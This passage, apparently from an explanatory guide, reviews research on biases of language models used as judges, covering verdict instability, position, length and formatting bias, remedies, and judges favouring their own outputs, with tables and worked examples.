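Yagubyan's data show the same pattern. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three votes on average, and reaching 95% took eleven. But on the 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 weren't enough for 95%.

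When a verdict is this unstable, the judge probably has no clear preference, and the owner could save money by treating the pair as a tie. The judges' separate scores support this. When they graded each answer alone on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so a 9 against an 8 is weak evidence that one answer is better.

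#### Does temperature 0 solve the problem?

Lowering the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request. The order of the answers could be another cause, since the main experiment shuffled it between runs. If the temperature test also shuffled the order, a judge that always picked the first answer would flip about half the time, and the verdict on one question did flip that often.

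When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict also changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on several tasks. The steadiest, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of MT-Bench comparisons. It was more consistent when it had to decide whether a summary contradicted its source. The table shows accuracy on that second task, averaged so that both kinds of summary count equally:

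| Judge | One ordinary run | Majority of three | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that voting improved performance by one to three points. Turning off randomness gives up that gain because every vote would be the same. They conclude that turning off randomness hurts performance, but the loss compared with one ordinary run is less clear, since it is under a point and may be due to chance. A judge at temperature 0 is more stable, but there is no sign in this test that it is more accurate.

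### Swapping the two answers

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The owner can test for it by asking the judge to compare the two email drafts twice, first with A on top and then with B on top. If draft B wins both times, the order made no difference, but if whichever draft is on top wins both times, the verdict depends on position.

Norman and colleagues ran this test on MT-Bench with all 21 of their judges and measured

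position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Each answer appears once in each position, so a judge without position bias should pick the first answer half the time. The difference between a judge's actual rate and 0.5 ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B picked the first answer either 69% or 31% of the time, but the formula doesn't show which position it favoured.

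A judge can have a strong position bias and still repeat itself almost perfectly, as this selection shows:

| Judge | Repeatability (1 = perfect) | Verdict changed after swap | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study. It nearly always gave the same verdict when the same answers appeared in the same order, partly because it kept favouring the same position. Repeating a prompt can't expose this bias because the answers stay in the same positions.

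MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen did after the order of the outputs was swapped, but it had little position bias, so its changes must have gone in both directions and nearly cancelled out. It was also less repeatable, so some verdicts would have changed without a swap. Measuring the effect of order therefore requires comparing how often verdicts change with and without a swap.

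The two figures for Qwen are hard to reconcile. Without ties, a position bias of 0.192 would mean that at least 38% of verdicts changed when the order was swapped, twice the reported share. Ties may explain part of the gap, or the two calculations may differ. The difference between the judges is probably more reliable than the exact size of the bias.

Order tends to matter more on difficult questions. The average share of verdicts that changed after swapping the two answers rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other isn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The share fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges best at finding the correct answer. Perhaps a judge relies on position when it can't identify the correct answer.

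#### A test that is too easy

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models by putting the same answer in both positions. None favoured either position by more than 0.04, and Soumik calls position bias "negligible". One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the second-largest position bias in Norman and colleagues' study.

Identical answers are an easy test because a judge can see that they match and call a tie. Position should matter most when two answers differ but are hard to rank, and Soumik's other results suggest that it does. When Claude Sonnet 4 compared MT-Bench answers in both orders, and any change of verdict counted as a tie, 32.8% of comparisons ended in ties. A more detailed prompt reduced this to 12.5%, so many of the ties probably came from changed verdicts, though some were ties in both orders.

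### Longer answers

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers whatever their quality. The obvious test is whether longer answers win more often. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict for every judge. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, so length seemed hardly to matter.

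To test for length bias, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts, then had the judges compare each original with its longer version. The extra text was mostly filler, so Soumik expected an unbiased judge to call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 if the shorter version always won to +1 if the longer one did.

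All five of Soumik's judges were also in the larger study, so we can compare the two measures:

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the padded version (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

In the rewriting test, three of these judges clearly favored padding and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavored it, although the correlations suggest that length doesn't affect any of their verdicts.

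Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, so the two that didn't reward padding could still recognize a more complete answer. The result doesn't show that the other three were judging completeness, since a judge that only counted words would have made the same choice.

### Why a correlation can miss a bias

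In a set of existing answers, length may correlate with the verdict because longer answers are better or worse for other reasons. A controlled rewrite changes only one feature of an answer, to test whether that feature affects the verdict.

Suppose the owner has 100 pairs of emails, and the longer email is better in 40 of them. A judge without length bias would pick the longer email 40 times. A second judge also picks it in those 40 pairs, but length sways it to pick the longer email in 10 others. It picks the longer email in half the pairs, so its verdicts show no overall preference for length, even though length caused ten mistakes. Conversely, if longer emails were better in 60 pairs, a perfect judge would pick them 60 times and look biased.

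Pooling tasks can also hide a strong length preference if a judge prefers long answers on some tasks and short ones on others. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, which uses the company's own benchmark data, reports that the answers its judges picked were shorter than the rejected ones in 17 of 22 tasks and longer in 5. The judges picked shorter newsletters but longer executive summaries. These are also correlations, so the judges may have been right to prefer different lengths for different tasks.

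Norman and colleagues' correlations may be too small for these explanations alone to account for them. Even if length had no effect, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 comparisons, yet all 21 values are below 0.011. The judges' results aren't independent, because they saw the same pairs, but something in the calculation may still have pushed the figures towards zero. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared, since they used only one prompt and one measure. The rewriting test is better evidence on whether length can change a verdict.

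#### What a fair rewrite must keep fixed

A rewrite isolates the effect of length or style only if the content stays the same. Suppose someone asks a model to turn a draft about a broken lamp into a list, and the model adds a request for a photograph, which the courier requires. The judge should now prefer the new version because of that request. A rewrite can also drop useful content, such as the reason for a recommendation.

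Even Soumik's padded answers aren't perfectly neutral, because some readers may find an extra explanation useful even though it contains no new facts. Nobody checked whether people would rate the padded and original answers as ties.

As with swapping, some verdicts would change even without a rewrite, so the test needs a repeat of the unchanged prompt as a baseline.

### Starting from human disagreements

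Most tests begin with a list of suspected biases. For example, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies twelve and measures each one by automatically altering answers. Such a list can include features that people also like and leave out biases nobody has thought of.

For *Auditing the Judge*, researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University collected cases in which judges and people chose different answers, and looked for features that could explain the difference. They then took cases in which the judge and people agreed, changed one of those features and asked the judge again. Any reversal therefore moved the judge away from the choice that people had made about the original answers.

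According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the first step used 1,830 cases in which the human and model verdicts were unanimously at odds, from five public datasets of preferences. The article gives these average reversal rates:

| Feature changed | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
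| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed its verdict most often for lists, in 39.4% of cases. In a separate test on held-out cases, it reversed 36.6% of its verdicts when an answer's length changed.

These effects are large, but some of the features affect more than presentation. An answer that focuses on implementation explains how to carry something out, which can make it more useful. A "comprehensive" list may cover points that the original left out. People might also have changed their minds after some of these rewrites, which would make the model's reversal reasonable.

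GPT-4o's 36.6% reversal rate can be consistent with the score of −0.04 that Soumik found for the same model, because the studies used different answers and counted differently. A reversal rate includes changes in both directions, whereas Soumik's score subtracts one direction from the other. If GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 30 of 100 pairs, the shorter one in 34 and called the rest ties, its score would be −0.04 even though it had picked a winner in 64 pairs that should have been ties. A judge with a score near zero has no overall leaning towards long or short answers, but length may still affect many of its verdicts.

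### Formatting, and what people like

Style bias is a tendency to favour formatting, tone or layout over content. Soumik compared plain prose with markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. The two versions in each pair had the same content and were shown in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was much closer to neutral, at 0.10.

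These scores alone don't prove that the judges are biased, because many people find a list easier to read than a dense paragraph. If the owner's customers prefer emails with numbered steps, a judge that prefers them too is doing its job. The relevant quantity is

excess preference = judge's preference rate − people's preference rate

Soumik therefore asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. On average, they chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, about 17 to 40 percentage points more than the people. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, slightly less than the people.

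The human sample is very small: even if we treat the 60 choices as independent, the true human rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 70%. One judge's rate of 97% is far above that range, but another's 73% is only just above it. The test also covered only one kind of style, and judges may react differently to tables or an informal tone.

Whether formatting helps the reader also depends on where the answer is displayed. Markdown appears as headings and bullets in a chat window, but as asterisks and hash signs when pasted into a plain-text email. A model judging the answer has no basis for marking the formatting down if its prompt doesn't specify where the answer will be read.

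### Searching for new biases automatically

Researchers can't think of every feature that might sway a judge, so some now use models to look for them. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to propose and detect biases, and tests them on JudgeBench, a benchmark with known correct answers. If an added feature makes a judge prefer a wrong answer to a right one, the feature has caused an error, whatever people think of the style. *BiasScope* also uses the biases it finds to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro.

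*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges without human labels by damaging good answers. The damaged version should be worse, so the right verdict is known in advance. Researchers can then check whether the order or length of the answers misleads the judge, in any language that has good answers to start from. But obvious damage makes the comparison easy, so a judge could pass and still rely on length when it compares two good emails.

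Neither approach shows what people like. A judge that slightly prefers friendly emails may pick worse answers on a math test and still suit a shop that wants them friendly. For matters of taste, the method in *Auditing the Judge* is more informative because its list of biases comes from human choices.

Stronger models still have these problems. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases by comparing verdicts before and after controlled edits. It found that most judges had severe biases and that even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

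### Looking inside the judge

All of these tests change the input and check whether the verdict changes. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead studies scoring bias through the network's internal activity.

As a model reads an email, each layer of the network represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A direction is a particular weighting of those numbers. If h is the hidden state and v is the direction, then

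h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

gives one number that shows how strongly the text points that way. A direction that tracked an answer's presentation rather than its content could, in principle, reveal the problem without a separate test for every bias. If two versions of an email mean the same but differ along that direction, and their scores differ accordingly, the judge is probably responding to presentation.

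Removing that part of the hidden state might also correct the score. But this could remove useful information too, because well-organized answers often are better. Someone would have to check that the corrected scores matched people's judgments more closely, and not only that layout affected them less. The shop owner couldn't make this correction with an ordinary commercial chatbot, because it doesn't give users access to its hidden states.

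### What the remedies gain and cost

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. One was a plain prompt that served as the baseline, so there were eight remedies. The main results cover four of them, tested on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The table shows the change in agreement with the labels, in percentage points, from the least improved of the five judges to the most improved:

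| Remedy | Calls to the model | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order, call a tie if the verdict changes | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Score five criteria from a rubric | 1 | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reason step by step before the verdict | 1 | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
| Rubric and reasoning, in both orders | 2 | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

The other four were a vote among three runs of one model (three calls), a vote among models from different developers, a reference answer, and a fuller combination of methods.

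Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice because it needed only one call and never reduced agreement on either benchmark, though the longer output costs somewhat more. Combining a rubric, reasoning and swapping produced the largest gain, raising Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. No remedy made a statistically significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

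The combination seems to have let the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash judge as well as the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4. Flash reached 71.0% at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, and Sonnet reached 69.5% at about 1.5 cents. Soumik reports that Flash outperformed stronger models, but its lead over Sonnet is six comparisons out of 400, and each figure has a margin of error of about five points.

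#### Why swapping seems to hurt

Swapping the order of the answers lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, and Soumik advises against it for high-stakes evaluation. But much of the loss probably comes from the scoring. Every pair in LLMBar has a winner, so a tie counts as a mistake. Where a judge's verdict depends on the order, it would otherwise pick the winner by luck about half the time. Swapping removes that credit, as the stricter scoring rule on JudgeBench does, without making the judge any worse at telling good answers from bad.

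Those ties can be useful. If an important decision depends on which answer the judge sees first, someone should look at the answers, and a single verdict would have hidden that dependence. Ties also explain the gains on MT-Bench, because people called many of those pairs ties and swapping the order produces more ties.

In a large ranking, randomizing the order of each pair stops position bias from consistently favouring one system and requires no extra calls. But it doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate, and the owner still wouldn't know which ones to check.

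#### Better agreement with the same bias

A remedy can raise a judge's agreement with people without removing its bias. With the combined method, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people much more often, but its preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced that preference to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No remedy reliably reduced length bias across the judges.

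The most direct way to deal with formatting is to remove it before judging. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting when comparing models, which for the lamp emails could mean pasting both as plain text. This works when layout doesn't matter to the user. Length can't be removed in the same way, because making two answers equally long means cutting or adding content.

Another remedy is to have the judge reconsider its verdict. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the judge or a separate critic model writes an analysis of possible bias in the first verdict. The judge then decides again after seeing that analysis, the two answers and its earlier choice. The prompt instructs it to treat the analysis as advice and use its own judgment. A judge told that it may have favoured the longer answer might still reject an answer that was both longer and better. Counting the right verdicts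 that become wrong, as well as the wrong ones that become right, would show whether this happens.

*Auditing the Judge* instead uses regression to estimate how much each feature affects the judge's verdict, then removes that effect without retraining the model. Some leaderboards adjust for length in a similar way.

For example, the model judge in the earlier table of weights had a total of −1.2 for the two lamp emails, which gave draft A a 23% chance of winning. If the numbered list in draft B accounted for −0.7 of that total, removing its effect would leave −0.5 and raise A's chance to 38%. The judge would still usually pick B because of its warmth and detail.

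EconoTimes reports that, in the researchers' tests, this kind of adjustment corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias, so roughly two-thirds remained. An adjustment can also go too far. If people choose the formatted version 57% of the time and the judge chooses it 90% of the time, removing the judge's whole preference for formatting would make it choose that version less often than people do.

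## Do models favour their own outputs?

Length and layout can sway a judge, and it may also matter who wrote the text. Suppose the lamp shop owner uses one chatbot for customer emails and wants to know whether a rival would do better. Both models answer 100 old complaints. The owner asks the first chatbot to pick the better reply in each pair, without telling it which model wrote which, and it picks its own reply 70 times.

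Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. The 70% win rate doesn't show whether this judge has it, because its replies may simply be better. At least three kinds of judge would produce the same figure:

| Judge | Own reply really better | Picks own when better | Picks own when worse | Own win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 70 of 100 | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% |
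| Biased | 50 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% |
| Inaccurate | 70 of 100 | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 70% |

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the difference between a judge's win rate for itself and the rate it deserves into two parts:

excess = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of pairs in which the judge's own reply is better, u is how often it picks its own reply when that reply is worse, and r is how often it does so when that reply is better. The biased judge has an excess of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The inaccurate judge makes 20 mistakes, but its excess is 0.3 × 0.33 − 0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0 because the mistakes in its favour cancel out those against it.

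The formula needs a, and the owner doesn't know a. Someone or something other than the judge has to decide which replies are better.

### Using other judges to estimate quality

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's bias as the share of wins it awards itself minus the share that outside judges award it. The three outside judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They were different types of model from those tested, but not always from different developers. Google made both Gemini and one of the tested models, Gemma 2 9B, and DeepSeek trained one of the tested reasoning models.

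Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rated its own answers slightly lower than the outside judges did. It gave them a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while the outside judges gave them 54.5%. A gap of two points on 500 questions could be chance, but there is no sign of an undeserved preference. Without the outside judges, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself mildly, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of only 50.0%.

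Chen and colleagues compared the outside judges' verdicts with people's on 100 questions. The judges gave one model 66% of the wins, and people gave it 63%. On individual questions, the judges and people agreed only 74% of the time (a kappa of about 0.43). The judges' mistakes mostly cancelled out in the total, but they wouldn't if all three judges favoured the same model's style more than people do.

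The bias scores fell sharply as model size increased. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest in its series, scored 41.7 points and the 14B version scored 2.1, so Chen and colleagues recommend larger models as judges.

However, a judge can get a high score without favouring itself. If a model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time and scores 42 points, almost exactly what the smallest Qwen got.

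### Judges that are merely unsure

Roytburg and colleagues designed a test that separates favouritism from guessing. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to that rival, and asked again:

self-preference = P(picks its own losing answer) − P(picks another model's losing answer)

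A judge that can't tell which answer is right will often pick the losing answer in both versions, so the difference will be near zero unless it also favours its own answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to the methods of four earlier studies, with 16 models and about 37,000 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

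The effect differed between MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. These are some of the 11 judges that took both tests:

| Judge | MATH500: picks own wrong answer | MATH500: self-preference | MMLU: picks own wrong answer | MMLU: self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 35.5% | +0.3 |
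| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | +1.4 | 43.2% | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% | −2.8 | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | +20.0 | 62.0% | +19.3 |

On MATH500, the 11 judges picked their own wrong answers 39% of the time on average, but they picked other models' wrong answers about as often. Their average self-preference was only 2 points, and seven judges scored below zero. Each judge was tested on problems it had failed to solve, so it presumably couldn't tell whose solution was right. Qwen2.5-72B was the main exception, with a self-preference of 20 points, but that figure is uncertain because the model had got only 20 problems wrong.

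On MMLU, self-preference averaged 7 points, and seven of the 11 judges still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may have given each model its own persuasive style, which influences its judgments, but they didn't test this.

Another possibility is that the judge repeats its own mistake. A model that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably accept "Sydney" when it judges, but not another model's "Melbourne". A commenter on the forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* makes this argument, and adds that the same would happen if one person answered in one sitting and judged in another. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Roytburg and colleagues got similar, if less precise, results when they kept only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the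 judge.

#### Are larger judges fairer?

Roytburg and colleagues also reanalysed the answers and labels that Chen and colleagues had released, and for the Qwen models the pattern with size reversed. In each row below, the rival is Llama 3.1 70B and the task is to answer everyday instructions:

| Judge | Picks its own losing answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
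| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model effectively chose at random, regardless of who had written the answer. The 32B model picked the losing answer much less often, but it was about twice as likely to do so when the answer was its own (22% compared with about 10%). A larger judge from this series therefore makes fewer unfair choices overall, but a larger share of them depends on who wrote the answer.

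A strong model's losing answers are often nearly good enough to win, so a judge might reasonably pick them more often than a weak model's. This may also explain part of the trend. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements from models of similar overall accuracy and got consistent results, which makes this explanation less likely.

The same problem may affect their test of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries. Both judges were about 20 points less likely to pick their own losing summaries than other models' losing ones. For GPT-4, the other models' summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which may have written better ones. The result gives no evidence that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries, but it doesn't establish a bias against them.

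### Comparing answers of equal quality

A different approach is to show the judge only pairs of equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

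Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues recorded how often each model picked its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, they had each model compare two equally good answers by other models, chose one of the two in advance, and recorded how often the model picked that one in both orders.

self-preference = share of own answers picked − share of designated answers picked

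| Judge | Own answer | Designated answer | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −23 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable preference. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 behaved quite differently, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

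Some of these models were poor judges in general. Yang and colleagues also tested all 20 models on pairs with a clear gap in quality, and seven picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. Of the other 13, six favoured their own outputs by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

#### What the baseline removes

Subtracting the baseline adjusts for judges that often change their verdict when the two answers are swapped, but it doesn't remove a judge's general taste in style. Yang and colleagues argue that it does, since that taste affects both comparisons. But either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is always about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever style the judge prefers. If a judge likes numbered lists and writes more of them than other models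 do, its liking for lists still counts as self-preference.

The "equal" answers are also only roughly equal. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by a median of 0.38 points, which is more than the 0.25 points allowed between two "equal" answers. Random errors average out over more than a thousand pairs per judge. But if GPT-5 and Gemini both disliked one model's style, they would consistently underrate its answers, and that model would appear to favour itself whenever it recognised its own answers as better.

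A shop owner choosing between two chatbots gets the wrong ranking whether the judge favours its own answers or only the style it writes in. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because a different judge that favours the same style would make the same mistake.

#### Does capability help?

Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. Their published figures also give a correlation of only about 0.17 between self-preference and the ability to spot the better of two clearly unequal answers, which could easily be chance with 20 models. Some capable models favoured themselves, some did the opposite, and a few were close to neutral. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports the study as finding that smarter models aren't fairer judges of their own work and may be more biased. The paper's abstract also suggests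 this, but the results support only the first claim.

### How the results fit together

All three studies show that how often a judge prefers its own outputs is a poor measure of bias, but they still find that some judges have an undeserved preference for their own outputs. The results differ on which judges do. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, slightly disfavoured them on MATH500, and disfavoured its own answers by 15 points in the equal-quality test. Llama 3.1 8B favoured itself by 7 points in Roytburg and colleagues' test on everyday instructions, but disfavoured itself by 6 in Yang and colleagues' test, which drew its instructions from the same collection.

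Some of the difference between the results comes from the methods. One study covers only answers that lost, the other covers answers that tied, and they use different rival models. But the difference also suggests that self-preference depends on the task and on the other answers in the comparison, so a user couldn't look it up as a fixed property of a model before choosing a judge. The models tested are also at least a generation older than those in use in late 2026, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

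### Where could the preference come from?

#### Recognising its own text

An early explanation was that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued for this in 2024, reporting that self-recognition and self-preference rose together in tests on news summaries. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, because a distinctive style could make a model's text both easier for it to identify and more appealing to it. The later test on the same kind of summaries also weakens the evidence that models unduly preferred their own, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to pick a losing summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

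#### Familiar text

A judge may also favour text that it finds predictable, without identifying the author. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the next word, given everything before it. If the model assigned every word a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model because it consists of words to which the model assigned a high probability.

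Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, cite earlier work in which judges overrated text to which they assigned high probability, and expect the same of models that judge image captions. This could also explain why judges favour related models, which tend to assign high probability to the same text. But if this were the only influence, every model should favour its own outputs, and nine of the 20 models Yang and colleagues tested did the opposite. Something else must outweigh the effect in those judges, perhaps a preference for longer or more detailed answers than they write themselves.

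Chen and colleagues tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same tone. With an "attractive" tone, the bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. This fits the familiarity explanation, since the rewritten text was no longer typical of either model. However, because a stronger model rewrote both answers, they may also have become closer in quality. That alone would lower the score of a judge that often guesses, because its deserved win rate would move towards 50%.

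#### Belonging to the same family

Family preference is a tendency to favour outputs from related models, such as those that share a developer or an underlying model. Koyama and colleagues had 12 models write captions for 4,500 pictures and score one another's captions. They adjusted the scores for how strict each judge was and for how highly the judges as a group rated each model's captions. A positive adjusted score means a judge favoured a model's captions more than the other judges did.

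All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions, whether or not the judge could also see captions written by people. Four of the models were built on Qwen. Nine of the 12 scores those four gave one another were positive, the second-highest count for any group of four. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, also favoured two of its successors.

These scores measure how far a judge stood out from the others, not how many extra points it gave a caption. If the other judges agree closely, a small difference in ratings can produce a large score. The captions were also only one sentence long, so the effect may be a different size for customer emails.

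#### Training on the judge's outputs

Developers often train new models on text generated by existing ones. If the judge generated a model's training data, that model may have picked up habits the judge scores highly. Researchers call this preference leakage. Tech Times describes three versions, in which the judge is the model that generated the data, a descendant of it, or a member of the same family. Preference leakage is hard for outsiders to detect because most developers don't disclose their training data.

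The LLaVA result fits this explanation, because the successors reused some of LLaVA-1.5's training data. But one successor also reused part of LLaVA-1.5's network, so the data may not be the cause.

Chen and colleagues give indirect evidence that training data affects self-preference. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations, and both models' bias scores fell to about 2 points or less when they judged each other's answers. Presumably the shared data made them write and judge more alike. Neither model had written that data, so the experiment doesn't test preference leakage directly, but it suggests that two models with the same training data might favour each other over a third model trained on different text.

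#### The judge's character

Developers now also train models to have a particular character, or a stable set of values and ways of responding. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, a small study posted in November 2026, Garg had models with different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote a story were also no better than other judges at recognising that model's character.

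This is a single experiment on stories, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. But it suggests that two judges can disagree because their developers trained them to have different characters, even when neither strongly favours its own outputs.

### Can a prompt reduce it?

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference, although it lowered some judges' preference for markdown. Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped in some cases but increased the bias of Qwen models. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to reason before answering. It still gave its own answers 53.8% of the wins, while outside judges gave them 49.0%.

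Yang and colleagues had more success with a prompt that makes the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on at least three of the five wins. Asking a narrower question each time is meant to reduce the influence of a familiar style. In four judges that had strongly favoured their own answers, the prompt reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%, and they were still about as good at spotting clearly better answers.

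Most of the improvement came from one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The bias of the other three must have fallen by less than 20% on average. Yang and colleagues didn't try the prompt on judges that disfavour their own answers.

### When does a judge from another family help?

An outside judge is most useful when the owner is comparing two chatbots and would otherwise ask one of them to decide. A third model, unrelated to either, at least has no answer of its own in the comparison. Using one can also correct for a model that underrates itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably would have done against models that write equally well.

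The owner needs an outside judge less when comparing two prompts for the same chatbot. The same model writes both emails, so a judge's preference for its own text should mostly cancel out. It may not cancel completely if one prompt asks for short, dry emails and the other leaves the model's usual style alone, because the usual style would be more familiar to the judge.

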